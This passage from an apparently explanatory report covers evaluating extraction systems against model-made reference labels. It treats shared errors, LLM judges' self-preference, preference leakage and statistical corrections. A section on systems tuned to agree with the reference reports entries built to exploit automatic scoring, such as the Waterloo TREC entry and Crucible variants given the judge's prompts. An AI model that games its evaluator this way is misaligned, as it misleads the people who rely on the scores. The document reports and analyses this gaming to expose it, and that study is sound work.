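*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern but draws the opposite conclusion. Three models from different companies read 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and chose the reason for each pupil's mistake, such as a slip in arithmetic or a misunderstood concept. The kappas between models ranged from .755 to .781. Two people labelled the same excerpts independently, with a kappa of .588, and then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers. The models' kappas with this human consensus were only .524 to .597.

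If errors were independent, the formula would predict a kappa of about .67 between a model and one person, and agreement with a settled consensus should be higher. All three models fell short of that. The test is rough, since there were six possible labels of unequal frequency, and with only 100 excerpts the best model's true kappa could be as high as .71. The people may also have shared some errors, because they had worked on the labelling rules together. But the models all diagnosed a misunderstood concept too readily.

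A shared error can also come from the prompt. In *NepPlural* (2026), several models assigned personas, such as "pro-migration", to 300 Nepali comments about migration. When the prompt required them to choose a persona, they agreed with each other more than native speakers did, yet their average F1 against the human labels was at most 0.50, mainly because they assigned personas to 116 comments in which people had found none. Models that were allowed to abstain identified most of these comments, with an F1 of 0.79 to 0.87. An evaluator who relied on agreement between models would have accepted the first set of labels.

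### References from another family and panels of models

The simplest precaution is to take the reference from a different model family than the candidate's, though how much this helps varies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product attributes for online shops, reported that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 when the judges came from the same family and 0.34 when they came from different families. That is a useful reduction, on a task close to extraction.

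*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same family agreed on a wrong verdict 8.4% of the time, and pairs from different families did so 8.9% of the time. Two families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which raised the second figure. Error correlations were only slightly lower across families than within them.

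An evaluator should still avoid using a candidate's close relatives as the reference model. This takes little effort, and results from Kim and colleagues suggest that shared errors raise the scores of close relatives the most. But it can't make the errors of two good models independent.

Another remedy is to build the reference from a majority vote of several models. If nine models were each right most of the time and their errors were independent, the vote would almost always be right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the models' answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

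To express how much information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

- effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors]

With k = 9 models and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

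The panel's combined vote was 72.0% accurate, but independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel's best model was 71.8% accurate alone. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they used the correct answers to weight the models.

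A panel is still useful when its members share errors, because an evaluator can't tell which model is best without human labels, and a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had only about 2.6 effective votes but still did better than any of its members. New prompts added little to that panel compared with new model families, so an evaluator limited to three runs should use three families instead of one model with three prompts.

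Voting can't correct items that every model gets wrong, because it can't select an answer that no model gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted that they would all be wrong on only 0.11%. Pairwise correlations, including the one in the formula for effective votes, can therefore greatly understate how often all the models in a panel fail together.

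### Reviewing items on which models agree

Human reviewers can correct such errors if they look at the items that contain them. To save time, reviewers usually see only the items on which models disagree. In the benchmark described in LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* (not Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), values that all the systems agree on become candidate answers, and a person looks at the document where the systems differ.

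Disagreement between models is a good guide to where most errors are. In Kohli's main test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and these contained about 251 of the majority vote's 280 errors. If reviewers had corrected all of those errors, the reference would have been about 97% accurate. The other 29 errors were among the 319 unanimous items, so the majority vote was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

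Those 29 errors are the most likely to distort later scores, because all nine models made them and a similar candidate will probably repeat them. Reviewing only disagreements therefore makes the reference much more accurate, but the remaining errors favour candidates that resemble the models used to build it.

micro1's *LongExtractionBench* includes a check for this problem. Its 225 documents average 358 pages and about 88,700 values each, far too many for people to extract by hand. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the answers. People then resolved the disagreements and also reviewed a sample of the values on which the two models agreed, to find out whether they had made the same mistake. micro1 acknowledges that the reference may still contain blind spots that the models share with the systems it scores. It gives neither the size of the sample nor the error rate in it, which would have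 told readers how serious that risk is. (Reducto, whose product came first, commissioned the benchmark and designed the drafting method.)

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. For 300 values, that limit is 1%, so in this collection of about 20 million values, up to 200,000 could still be wrong. As with any audit sample, the values should come from many different documents.

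Reviewers should check even the values a model is most confident about. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, at rates of 80.5% to 92.8% depending on the dataset.

Checking agreed values against the source finds false items but not missing ones, since an item that every model missed isn't in the list to be sampled. Kummer's list of red flags, for example, was missing two. To catch such omissions, someone has to read at least a few whole documents and extract the items without seeing the models' outputs.

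## When the reference model scores itself or models trained on its outputs

Models can make the same mistakes without any known connection between them. In circular evaluation there is a connection: the reference and the candidate share a source, so part of their agreement is built in. This can happen in four ways:

- The reference model is also one of the candidates.
- The reference model also decides which items match, or gives verdicts on the candidates' outputs.
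- The candidate learned from the reference model's outputs during training.
- Someone adjusted the candidate's prompt or design until its output agreed with the reference model's.

One evaluation can contain several of these links, and even a looser link may cause problems. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) warns that evaluation may become circular whenever the judge and the model it grades belong to the same family.

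### The reference model as a candidate

Scoring the reference model's stored output against itself gives an F1 and a Jaccard similarity of exactly 1, however many errors the output contains. Running the model again on the same documents usually gives slightly lower scores, which measure only its consistency. Either way, the model will probably rank first, even if one of the candidates agrees better with people.

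*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* warned in 2023 that a model that both labels documents and searches them might get a perfect score. In extraction, the reference model is often too expensive to be a serious candidate, but evaluators may still want to include it in the results table for comparison. Its row should then show its score against human labels on the audit sample, alongside the candidates' scores on that sample.

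A list pooled from several candidates' findings, like Kummer's list of red flags, has a milder form of the same problem. If one candidate reports a false flag and it gets into the list, that candidate gains a true positive and every other candidate gains a false negative. The search competition TREC also builds its answer keys from pools, but as Soboroff describes, a person decides which of the pooled documents are relevant. An evaluator without a human reviewer can rebuild the list without each candidate's findings in turn and see how far that candidate's score falls.

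### Self-preference in verdicts

When the reference model also grades outputs, self-preference can affect the scores. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that leading models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to favour them. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more strongly. According to the summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), further training strengthened both effects.

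A model that writes better summaries than others should prefer its own, and summaries have no answer key to show whether a preference is good judgement or bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where every answer could be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each comparison ran twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and conflicting choices counted as a tie.

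Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer.

When the same model was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on multiple-choice questions. Both findings can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right and the other model wrong on 180 problems, and the reverse is true on 20. If it chooses its own answer on 175 of the 180 and 17 of the 20, then 91% of its choices in its own favour are correct (175 of 192), even though it chose its own answer on 85% of the problems it got wrong.

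This matters for extraction because a judge that can see the source document could in principle notice when a candidate is right and the reference is wrong. The results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the model that wrote the reference is poorly suited to catching such errors.

### A dispute over how to measure self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the choices that look harmful. A question that a model got wrong is hard for that model, so the model may also be bad at judging other answers to it. It could choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right.

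One test for self-preference replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers over right ones 50% of the time, and chooses other models' wrong answers to the same questions 45% of the time. Then only the five-point difference can be self-preference.

Applying this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons, left an average of only 10.4% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On the two news summary datasets, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 49% and 47% of the time, but it chose other models' inferior summaries 18 and 23 points more often.

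Self-preference remained in some cases. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference than smaller ones. The two papers also differ on whether having judges write out their reasoning first helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including an increase for some Qwen models.

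Some of this research itself uses models' outputs as ground truth. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which of two summaries was worse, after checking its prompt against a small number of human judgements. For chat answers and translations, they used the majority vote of three other models. Barzdukas and colleagues also took their correct answers from a panel of three models, and checked 283 of the panel's decisions by hand. If a panel shares a judge's preferences, it will classify some of the judge's biased choices as justified. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that their model-made labels may contain other biases and recommend human labels for future work. The results on maths, programming and multiple-choice questions don't have this weakness.

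*Eval-Pair Matrix* reduces the need for a panel by introducing a contradiction between an answer and the original source passages, then testing whether the judge detects it. Because the error is known, the researchers can compare how the judge treats its own model's answers and those of two other models without asking a third party which answer is better.

### The effect of authorship labels

An August 2026 experiment came closer to extraction because it removed writing style altogether. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a story, and did so 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

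When the judges weren't told which model had made each selection, seven of the ten still scored their own selections higher on average than the others. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and removed two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

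In a second experiment, each judge scored pairs of selections, one of them its own, that it had previously rated about equally. The prompt described each selection as "your own selection" in some runs and as the work of "another language model" in others, regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average compared with the "another" label, and the true author made no significant difference. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the "own" label had a smaller effect on overall quality scores, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it lowered scores for feasibility.

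An evaluator who uses a model for matching can avoid this effect by calling the two lists A and B and varying which comes first. Telling the model to be fair is less promising. When Barzdukas and colleagues reminded a judge model about self-preference, it didn't correct any of its unjustified choices. They could reverse 97% of those choices by altering the model's internal activity, but the most effective alterations also reversed about half or more of the choices where the model had rightly preferred its own summary.

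A model's selections resemble one another even when their author is hidden. Each of the ten models picked sets whose Jaccard similarity with its other sets was higher than chance, and a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. A second run of the reference model would therefore have an advantage when scored against the first, even if an exact-match program did the scoring.

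### Candidates trained on the reference model's outputs

Developers often train a small model (the student) on text written by a larger one (the teacher). If the teacher later grades the student, it may give the student higher scores for habits it learned from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The students answered questions from two public tests of chat ability, and the teachers chose between the answers of two students at a time. For each student, the leakage is:

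- leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

If GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini prefers the same student's answers 40% of the time, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that average, so the leakage is 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for GPT-4o's student and Gemini's student.

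For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good, each would have won about 62% of the time when its own teacher was the judge and 38% when the other teacher was. The score was 16.4% for the students of Llama and Gemini, and about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. A score of zero means that the two judges made similar choices, but both could still favour their students over a model trained in some other way.

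Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students throughout.

| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A closely related version in the judge's family | 8.9% |
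| A more distant version in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The effect is therefore almost as strong with an intermediate model. The lower figures for family members suggest that a different version of the teacher is a safer judge than the teacher itself. But the judges in the last row were older, weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and a judge that chooses more randomly would also produce a lower score.

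The training method also matters. The 23.6% score is for students trained to imitate the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when they received no training but saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the effect in proportion, with no threshold below which it vanished.

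The smallest students had the highest scores, which is a problem for anyone testing cheap models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur in every answer, such as formatting. In a version of the test with a newer Gemini judge, they had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could identify their own students' answers no better than by guessing, so they weren't favoring those answers because they recognized them.

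Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, so most extraction tasks should be less vulnerable to it. These scores also measure judges' verdicts, so they don't apply directly to scoring against a fixed reference. With a fixed reference and a strict matching rule, style has little effect, but the student can still learn the teacher's errors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the reference model gets 900 right, an untrained candidate gets 800 right, and the two match on about 727 if their errors are independent. After training on the reference model's labels for other documents, the candidate gets 820 right, including 800 that the reference model also gets right. It also repeats 70 of the reference model's 100 errors, so the two now match on 870 documents. The candidate's apparent accuracy has risen by about 14 points and its true accuracy by two.

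Evaluators may not know that a candidate is a student, because developers often don't disclose their training data. Li and colleagues found possible bias toward students on public leaderboards. A leaderboard that used GPT-4 as the judge ranked three Vicuna models, which they classify as GPT-4's students, an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. This is weak evidence because it covers few models and the leaderboards differ in many other ways.

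### Systems tuned to agree with the reference

A candidate can also come to resemble the reference model without any training. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 against the reference model has tuned the candidate to that model. Some of the improvement may be real, but some may come from copying the reference model's habits, such as listing every subsidiary of a company separately.

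The usual precaution is to hold out some documents for the final test. This shows whether a prompt works only on the documents used for tuning, but a prompt that copies the reference model's habits will still score well, because the model has the same habits on the new documents.

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have debated this problem in the most detail. Soboroff contends that finding relevant documents and judging relevance are the same task. If a model were good at judging relevance, developers would use it as the search engine, and the evaluation would compare the model with itself.

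*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, which Soboroff co-wrote, appeared two months after his article and concluded that automatic labels could replace human ones at TREC 2024. Those labels came from UMBRELA, a free program that uses GPT-4o to grade how well a passage answers a query. UMBRELA reproduces a method that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used since late 2022. The organisers of TREC 2024 released the queries only a few weeks before the deadline to reduce the chance that any model had already seen the answers.

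Clarke and Dietz replied that the close match between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one depends on few entries using a similar judge themselves. A team from Clarke's university, Waterloo, submitted one that did, with the aim of exploiting the automatic scoring. The team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them mainly by GPT-4o's preferences. The entry came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human ones. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so the entry didn't need a copy of the official labels to gain an advantage.

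Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered all the systems' results using UMBRELA's own labels. Among the top 60 systems, Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of pairs in the opposite order rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, tau was −0.40, so most pairs were in the opposite order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human ones.

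This is an extreme case because the systems used exactly the labels they were later scored against. A real team would have to run the judge itself and would get slightly different grades. The human ranking also rests, again, on only 27 queries. But the score inflation is too large for either limitation to explain.

Reordering the results with UMBRELA also improved the systems according to human labels. Another Waterloo entry, which used a model to reorder the results of an ordinary search, rose from ninth place to fourth under human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to build judges into their systems even if they don't want to cheat, but a judge built into a system can no longer measure how much that system has improved.

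In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a task closer to extraction. Systems had to write reports that covered a list of key facts, each written as a question with its accepted answers. People had written the lists for 19 topics without help from a model, and a program based on Llama 3.3 70B checked which facts each report contained. The researchers built a system called Crucible that drafts its own list of key facts and then writes a report to cover them.

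Dietz and colleagues gave some versions of Crucible inside knowledge of the evaluation. One used the judge's own prompts to discard any sentence the judge wouldn't accept, and another received the human list of facts. They report that such knowledge makes near-perfect scores possible. More worryingly, they observed that Crucible generated some of the facts on the list without being given it. For a report on lawsuits against Bayer, it independently generated a question that was also on the human list, about how much a court had ordered the company to pay one plaintiff.

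Even a human-written reference can introduce circularity if systems can predict its contents. A model-written list is easier to predict, especially for a system that uses the same model. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the answers secret, using several judging prompts, and holding back at least one model so that developers can't tune against it.

### Rescoring with an unrelated judge

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) used a held-back model in this way in *PRISM*. PRISM is a program that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model was given. The researchers compared this list with a reference list, much as in extraction. They measured the share of reference instructions that PRISM found (coverage) and the share of PRISM's listed items that had no support.

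During training, a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored PRISM's lists, and PRISM learned to produce lists that scored higher. Gemma also scored the finished system, so part of the improvement could have come from PRISM learning what Gemma accepts. To check this, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-5.5, which comes from another company and played no part in training, score the same outputs.

Both judges were first checked against human labels. On coverage, Gemma's kappa was 0.817 and GPT-5.5's was 0.813. On unsupported items, the figures were 0.705 and 0.760. This check matters because a change in the scores would have been hard to interpret if the second judge had been much worse than the first.

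| System | Coverage: Gemma | Coverage: GPT-5.5 | Unsupported: Gemma | Unsupported: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles, an earlier method | 0.536 | 0.503 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| PRISM before training with the judge | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| PRISM after training with the judge | 0.767 | 0.735 | 0.020 | 0.051 |

Every score was somewhat worse with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but the order on coverage stayed the same. Training with the judge raised coverage by 0.076 with Gemma as the scorer and by 0.046 with GPT-5.5, so about 40% of the gain measured with Gemma disappeared when the scorer changed. Training also reduced unsupported items by 0.017 with Gemma as the scorer and by 0.034 with GPT-5.5. Most of the benefit from training therefore seems to be real.

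The check covers only the judge. The reference lists still came from Qwen3.5-9B, the model PRISM is built on, and PRISM was first trained to imitate lists from the same model. Any instruction that Qwen tends to omit could therefore be missing from both the reference and PRISM's output. In an audit of 50 training examples, people judged 176 of 180 listed instructions correct, but this doesn't measure how many instructions the lists left out. A fuller check would have an unrelated model write new reference lists for the test prompts.

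Any evaluator can do the same with an extraction test by labelling some of the documents with a second reference model and rescoring the saved outputs. Suppose candidate P learned from reference model A, and candidate Q is unrelated to both reference models. P scores 0.88 against A and 0.80 against the new model, while Q scores 0.83 and 0.82. P's lead disappears when the reference changes, so it isn't good evidence that P is better. If P had stayed ahead, its lead would be more credible, though not certain, since even unrelated models share errors. The gap between candidates is important because a stricter reference can lower every candidate's score, as GPT-5.5 did.

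### When copying is the goal

Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure agreement with the reference model itself. A company may be satisfied with the expensive model it already uses to process documents and want a cheaper one that produces the same results. Soboroff points out that comparing outputs with an answer key measures them "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". This limitation matters when someone needs the truth about a contract, but not when the goal is to replace a model without disrupting the systems that use its output.

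In that case, it is sensible to train the cheap model on the expensive one's outputs and to tune its prompt for higher agreement. The test documents must still be separate from those used for training and tuning, and they should resemble the documents that the company will process. Even correcting one of the expensive model's errors can count against the cheap model if other software or staff have adapted to the old answer. If the company does want corrections, it needs to measure accuracy, using human labels to tell a correction from a new mistake.

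The expensive model's agreement with itself is a useful baseline. If two of its runs on the same documents have a Jaccard similarity of 0.94, a cheap model that scores 0.91 against one of those runs changes the output only slightly more than rerunning the expensive model would. The company should also compare the two models field by field, because a cheap model that matches 99% of company names but only 80% of loan amounts may not be an acceptable replacement.

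The reference also has to be the model that the company is replacing. In Kummer's test, Opus 4.8 found 73% of the red flags on Gemini's list and GLM-5.2 found 68%. A company that uses Opus can't tell from these similar scores how much switching to GLM would change, because the share of flags that both models found could be anywhere from 41% to 68%. It would have to compare GLM's output directly with Opus's.

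## Correcting the scores with a small set of human labels

A candidate that scores 0.85 against a reference model whose Jaccard similarity with human labels is 0.90 could have a true score anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. The evaluator can narrow this range to a few hundredths by using the audit sample, which people have already labelled to check the reference model. The evaluator can score the candidate on that sample against both the human labels and the reference model's labels, then adjust the candidate's score on the whole collection by the difference.

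### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for researchers who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system, in fields from astronomy to ecology. For extraction, it combines three averages:

- A = the candidate's mean Jaccard similarity with the reference model on all documents
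- B = the candidate's mean Jaccard similarity with the reference model on the audit sample
- H = the candidate's mean Jaccard similarity with the human labels on the audit sample
- corrected score = A + (H − B)

Suppose the candidate scores 0.85 against the reference model's labels on 5,000 documents. People label a random 200 of these, and on those 200 the candidate scores 0.84 against the reference model's labels and 0.76 against the human labels. Using the reference model's labels inflates the candidate's score by 0.08, so the corrected score is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77.

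The human labels alone would have given a score of 0.76. The corrected score is slightly higher because the audited documents seem to have been a little harder than average for this candidate. Measured against the reference model's outputs, it scored 0.84 on those documents and 0.85 overall.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both parts of the sum. With N documents in total and n in the audit sample, the 95% margin is:

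- 1.96 × √(variance of the scores against the reference model / N + variance of the differences / n)

The "differences" here are each audited document's score against people minus its score against the reference model. If the scores against the reference model have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the differences have one of 0.15, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.20²/5,000 + 0.15²/200), or about 0.02. The candidate's true score is therefore probably between 0.75 and 0.79. (Strictly, the formula is for audited documents that are not among the N, but here the overlap changes the margin by less than 0.001.)

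Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audited documents. Running the reference model on a million more documents would reduce the margin only from 0.0215 to 0.0208. If the scores against the human labels have a standard deviation of 0.22, using only those labels would give 0.76 ± 0.03.

Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions, so the method works whatever kind of errors the reference model makes. This holds even if the candidate learned from the reference model's outputs, because the audit sample measures the resulting overlap. A poor reference model widens the interval but doesn't bias the corrected score. Errors in the human labels do bias it, because the method treats those labels as correct.

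*PERRY* (2025), a paper on estimating how well decision rules would perform, gives the formula for any numerical outcome, including a document's Jaccard similarity or F1. An F1 computed from pooled counts is not an average over documents, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But pooled F1 equals twice the mean number of matches per document, divided by the sum of the mean lengths of the candidate's list and the human list. The evaluator can correct the mean number of matches and the mean length of the human list separately, then use them to calculate F1. To get an interval, the evaluator can resample whole documents.

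### Giving the reference model less weight

If a candidate's scores against the reference model say little about its scores against people, the adjustment can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, solves this with a weight, λ:

- corrected score = H + λ × (A − B)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the human-only score. Dorner and colleagues give the value that makes the interval narrowest:

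- λ = covariance of the two scores / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the scores against the reference model]

In the worked example, λ is 0.79, the score is still 0.77 and the margin hardly changes. The weight λ matters more when the reference model is bad at the task. It is then close to 0, and the evaluator does no worse than with human labels alone. That guarantee depends on knowing the right λ, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from the audit sample, which is risky if the sample has only a few dozen documents.

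### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When each answer is simply right or wrong, there is an older alternative. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that grade other models. It uses two properties of the judge:

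- sensitivity = the share of right answers that the judge accepts
- specificity = the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects

A reference model again counts as a judge that accepts matching answers. A candidate's apparent accuracy therefore combines accepted right answers and accepted wrong ones:

- apparent accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

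- true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the example from Lee and colleagues has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so it rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It overrates candidates whose true accuracy is below 75%, because they produce more wrong answers for it to accept, and underrates those above 75%.

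| True accuracy | Apparent accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 60% | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% |
| 75% | 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 75% | (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 75% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87% | (0.87 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 95% |

This judge also shrinks every gap between candidates to 60% of its true size. The correction restores the gap by dividing by 0.60, but this magnifies any sampling error by the same factor.

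The resulting loss of precision can be serious. For the candidate with 50% accuracy, with an audit sample of 200 answers and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points. The margin is about 7 points using the human labels alone and about 5.5 using prediction-powered inference with the best λ.

Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than a human-only score using the same labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction is more precise only for candidates with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark,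 the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The Rogan-Gladen correction suits fields with one answer each. For open-ended lists, it can correct precision, since each returned item is right or wrong, but not recall, because items the candidate left out receive no verdict.

### When the audited documents differ from the rest

The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it works even when the audited documents are easier or harder for the candidate than the rest. Suppose a candidate is 75% accurate on the audited documents and 50% accurate on the others, and the same judge scores both sets. The judge's scores put its accuracy at 75% on the audited documents and 60% on the others. Because the apparent and true accuracy match on the audited documents, prediction-powered inference makes no adjustment and leaves the estimate for the others at 60%, which is 10 points too high.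 The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They held true accuracy at 50% on the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% on the audited data. Prediction-powered inference became biased as the two accuracies diverged, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate didn't.

The simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, but documents that are harder for the candidate are often harder for the reference model too. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% on the harder documents, the apparent accuracy on them is 55%. Prediction-powered inference still gives 55%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 42%, which is further from the true 50%. Lee and colleagues note that length and style could change a judge's error rates, and suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long texts.

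Both methods avoid this problem if the human-labeled examples are a random sample of the collection the evaluator wants to describe. Prediction-powered inference is then the better choice because its intervals are narrower. The Rogan-Gladen correction is mainly useful when the human labels come from an older or different collection and there is good reason to think the reference model makes errors at the same rates on both collections.

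### How much further human labels go

The benefit of adding model labels depends on ρ, the correlation between a candidate's score against people and its score against the reference model, measured across documents or answers. With unlimited model labels and the best λ, each human label does the work of:

- 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels

| ρ | ρ² | How many times as far human labels go |
|---|---|---|
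| 0.45 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 10 |

For a limited collection, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative on their own:

- effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

In the worked example, ρ is about 0.75, so the 200 audited documents give about as precise an estimate as 430 would with human labels alone. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made the human labels as useful as about 1.5 times as many used alone. If ρ² is below 0.2, the evaluator might as well use only the human labels.

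A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a candidate gets 95% of its answers right, and a judge accepts 95% of answers at random. The judge's verdict will be correct 90.5% of the time, and the candidate's apparent accuracy will match its true accuracy of 95%. But ρ is zero, so the judge's verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed. The evaluator can't know that the apparent accuracy is right without enough human labels to measure the accuracy directly.

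### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, can't exceed 0.5 when answers are scored as right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the candidate. Using the judge's scores can then at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method could do better with the same random sample and the same right-or-wrong verdicts.

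An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a candidate gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and so does the reference model. Each of the reference model's 100 errors produces a mistaken verdict on the candidate. The verdicts are most informative when the reference model rejects all 100 of the candidate's wrong answers and also rejects 100 right ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the human labels give the same precision as 1.8 times as many labels used alone.

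The limit improves when a strong model scores much weaker ones, which is the usual reason for using a reference model. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, a judge that is 90% accurate makes a quarter as many mistakes as a candidate that is 60% accurate, so ε is 1/4 and the limit is 8.

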